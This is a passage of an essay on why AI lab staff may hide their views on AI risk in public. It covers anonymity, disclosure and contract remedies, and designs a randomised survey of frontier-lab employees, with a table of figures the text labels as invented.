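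Social pressure may still have shaped what the participants believed. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out a wish to conform.

### What employers and funders could change

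All these methods try to work around the penalty for speaking. Institutions can also reduce the penalty, or make it easier for listeners to take it into account.

A pollster needs to know that a respondent works at a frontier lab, but not who she is. An outside organisation could let staff draw one-use codes from a box of sealed envelopes. It could also withhold results for any group of fewer than 20, since a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. But readers can't check an anonymous forecaster's past record or ask her what she meant.

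Researchers who speak publicly could disclose their grants and, in broad bands, the value of their lab shares. Listeners would then know whether a speaker has $50,000 or $5 million at stake. In Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, however, naming each expert's leaning weakens the reputational reward for speaking against it. Disclosure may therefore help people interpret what a researcher says but make her less willing to say anything unexpected.

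Protected channels to a regulator or a board are most useful to someone with evidence, such as the results of a failed safety test. Whistleblower law offers much less to someone who only thinks the risk is 20 percent. A company could help such an employee by promising in its contracts never to treat a personal estimate of AI risk as disparagement or a leak.

### A study of lab staff

AI experts have already taken part in reciprocal scoring and structured debate in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration. Those projects measured how much people disagree. A different study could measure the gap between what lab staff say in private and what they say in public.

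A university team with no money from AI companies or risk-focused donors could recruit 1,600 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All would agree to take part in any of three versions of a survey before learning which one they would get. The team would then randomly assign 400 to answer under their own names on a public website, 400 to answer anonymously, and 800 to use randomised response with their own dice. The last group is larger because randomised response gives noisier results.

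All participants would answer the same yes-or-no question: is there at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2050? They would also say whether they expect their own employer to handle the danger responsibly, since a person could exaggerate the risk from AI in general while excusing their own company. A neutral question, such as whether physicists will identify dark matter by 2050, would show whether people answer more cautiously under their own names. Participants would also guess how many of their colleagues said yes to the first question.

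| Possible result | Yes, named | Yes, anonymous | Yes, randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say what they believe | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reticence in public | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Reticence even in anonymous surveys | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Alarm in public | 50% | 40% | 40% |

(Invented figures.)

With groups of this size, a 10-point gap between named and anonymous answers would be about three times its standard error. The study would have a good chance of detecting a gap between anonymous and randomised-response answers only if that gap were at least about 12 points.

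Recruitment would be the biggest difficulty. At the 10 percent response rate of the last AI Impacts survey, the team would have to invite 16,000 people. The companies could encourage their staff to take part, but some would then wonder who would see their answers. A smaller version could drop randomised response and recruit 800 people, but the team would then have to trust the anonymous answers.

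Requiring people to accept the risk of being named would also put off those most afraid of it, so the study would probably underestimate reticence. Others might agree and then back out. If 120 of the 400 refused to publish their answers, the remaining 280 would be unusually bold. The team should offer the 120 an anonymous form and report how many privately said yes. It should also avoid the weeks around a share listing and run every version in the same fortnight, since a new attack by AI agents could change people's answers between versions.

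Even if everyone answered an anonymous survey sincerely, the results would not show whether money or friends had already shaped their beliefs. Researchers could look for such influence by repeating the survey each year and asking whether respondents had sold their shares or changed employers. If people's risk estimates rose after they sold their shares, and the estimates of colleagues who kept theirs did not, owning shares had probably made the sellers less worried.
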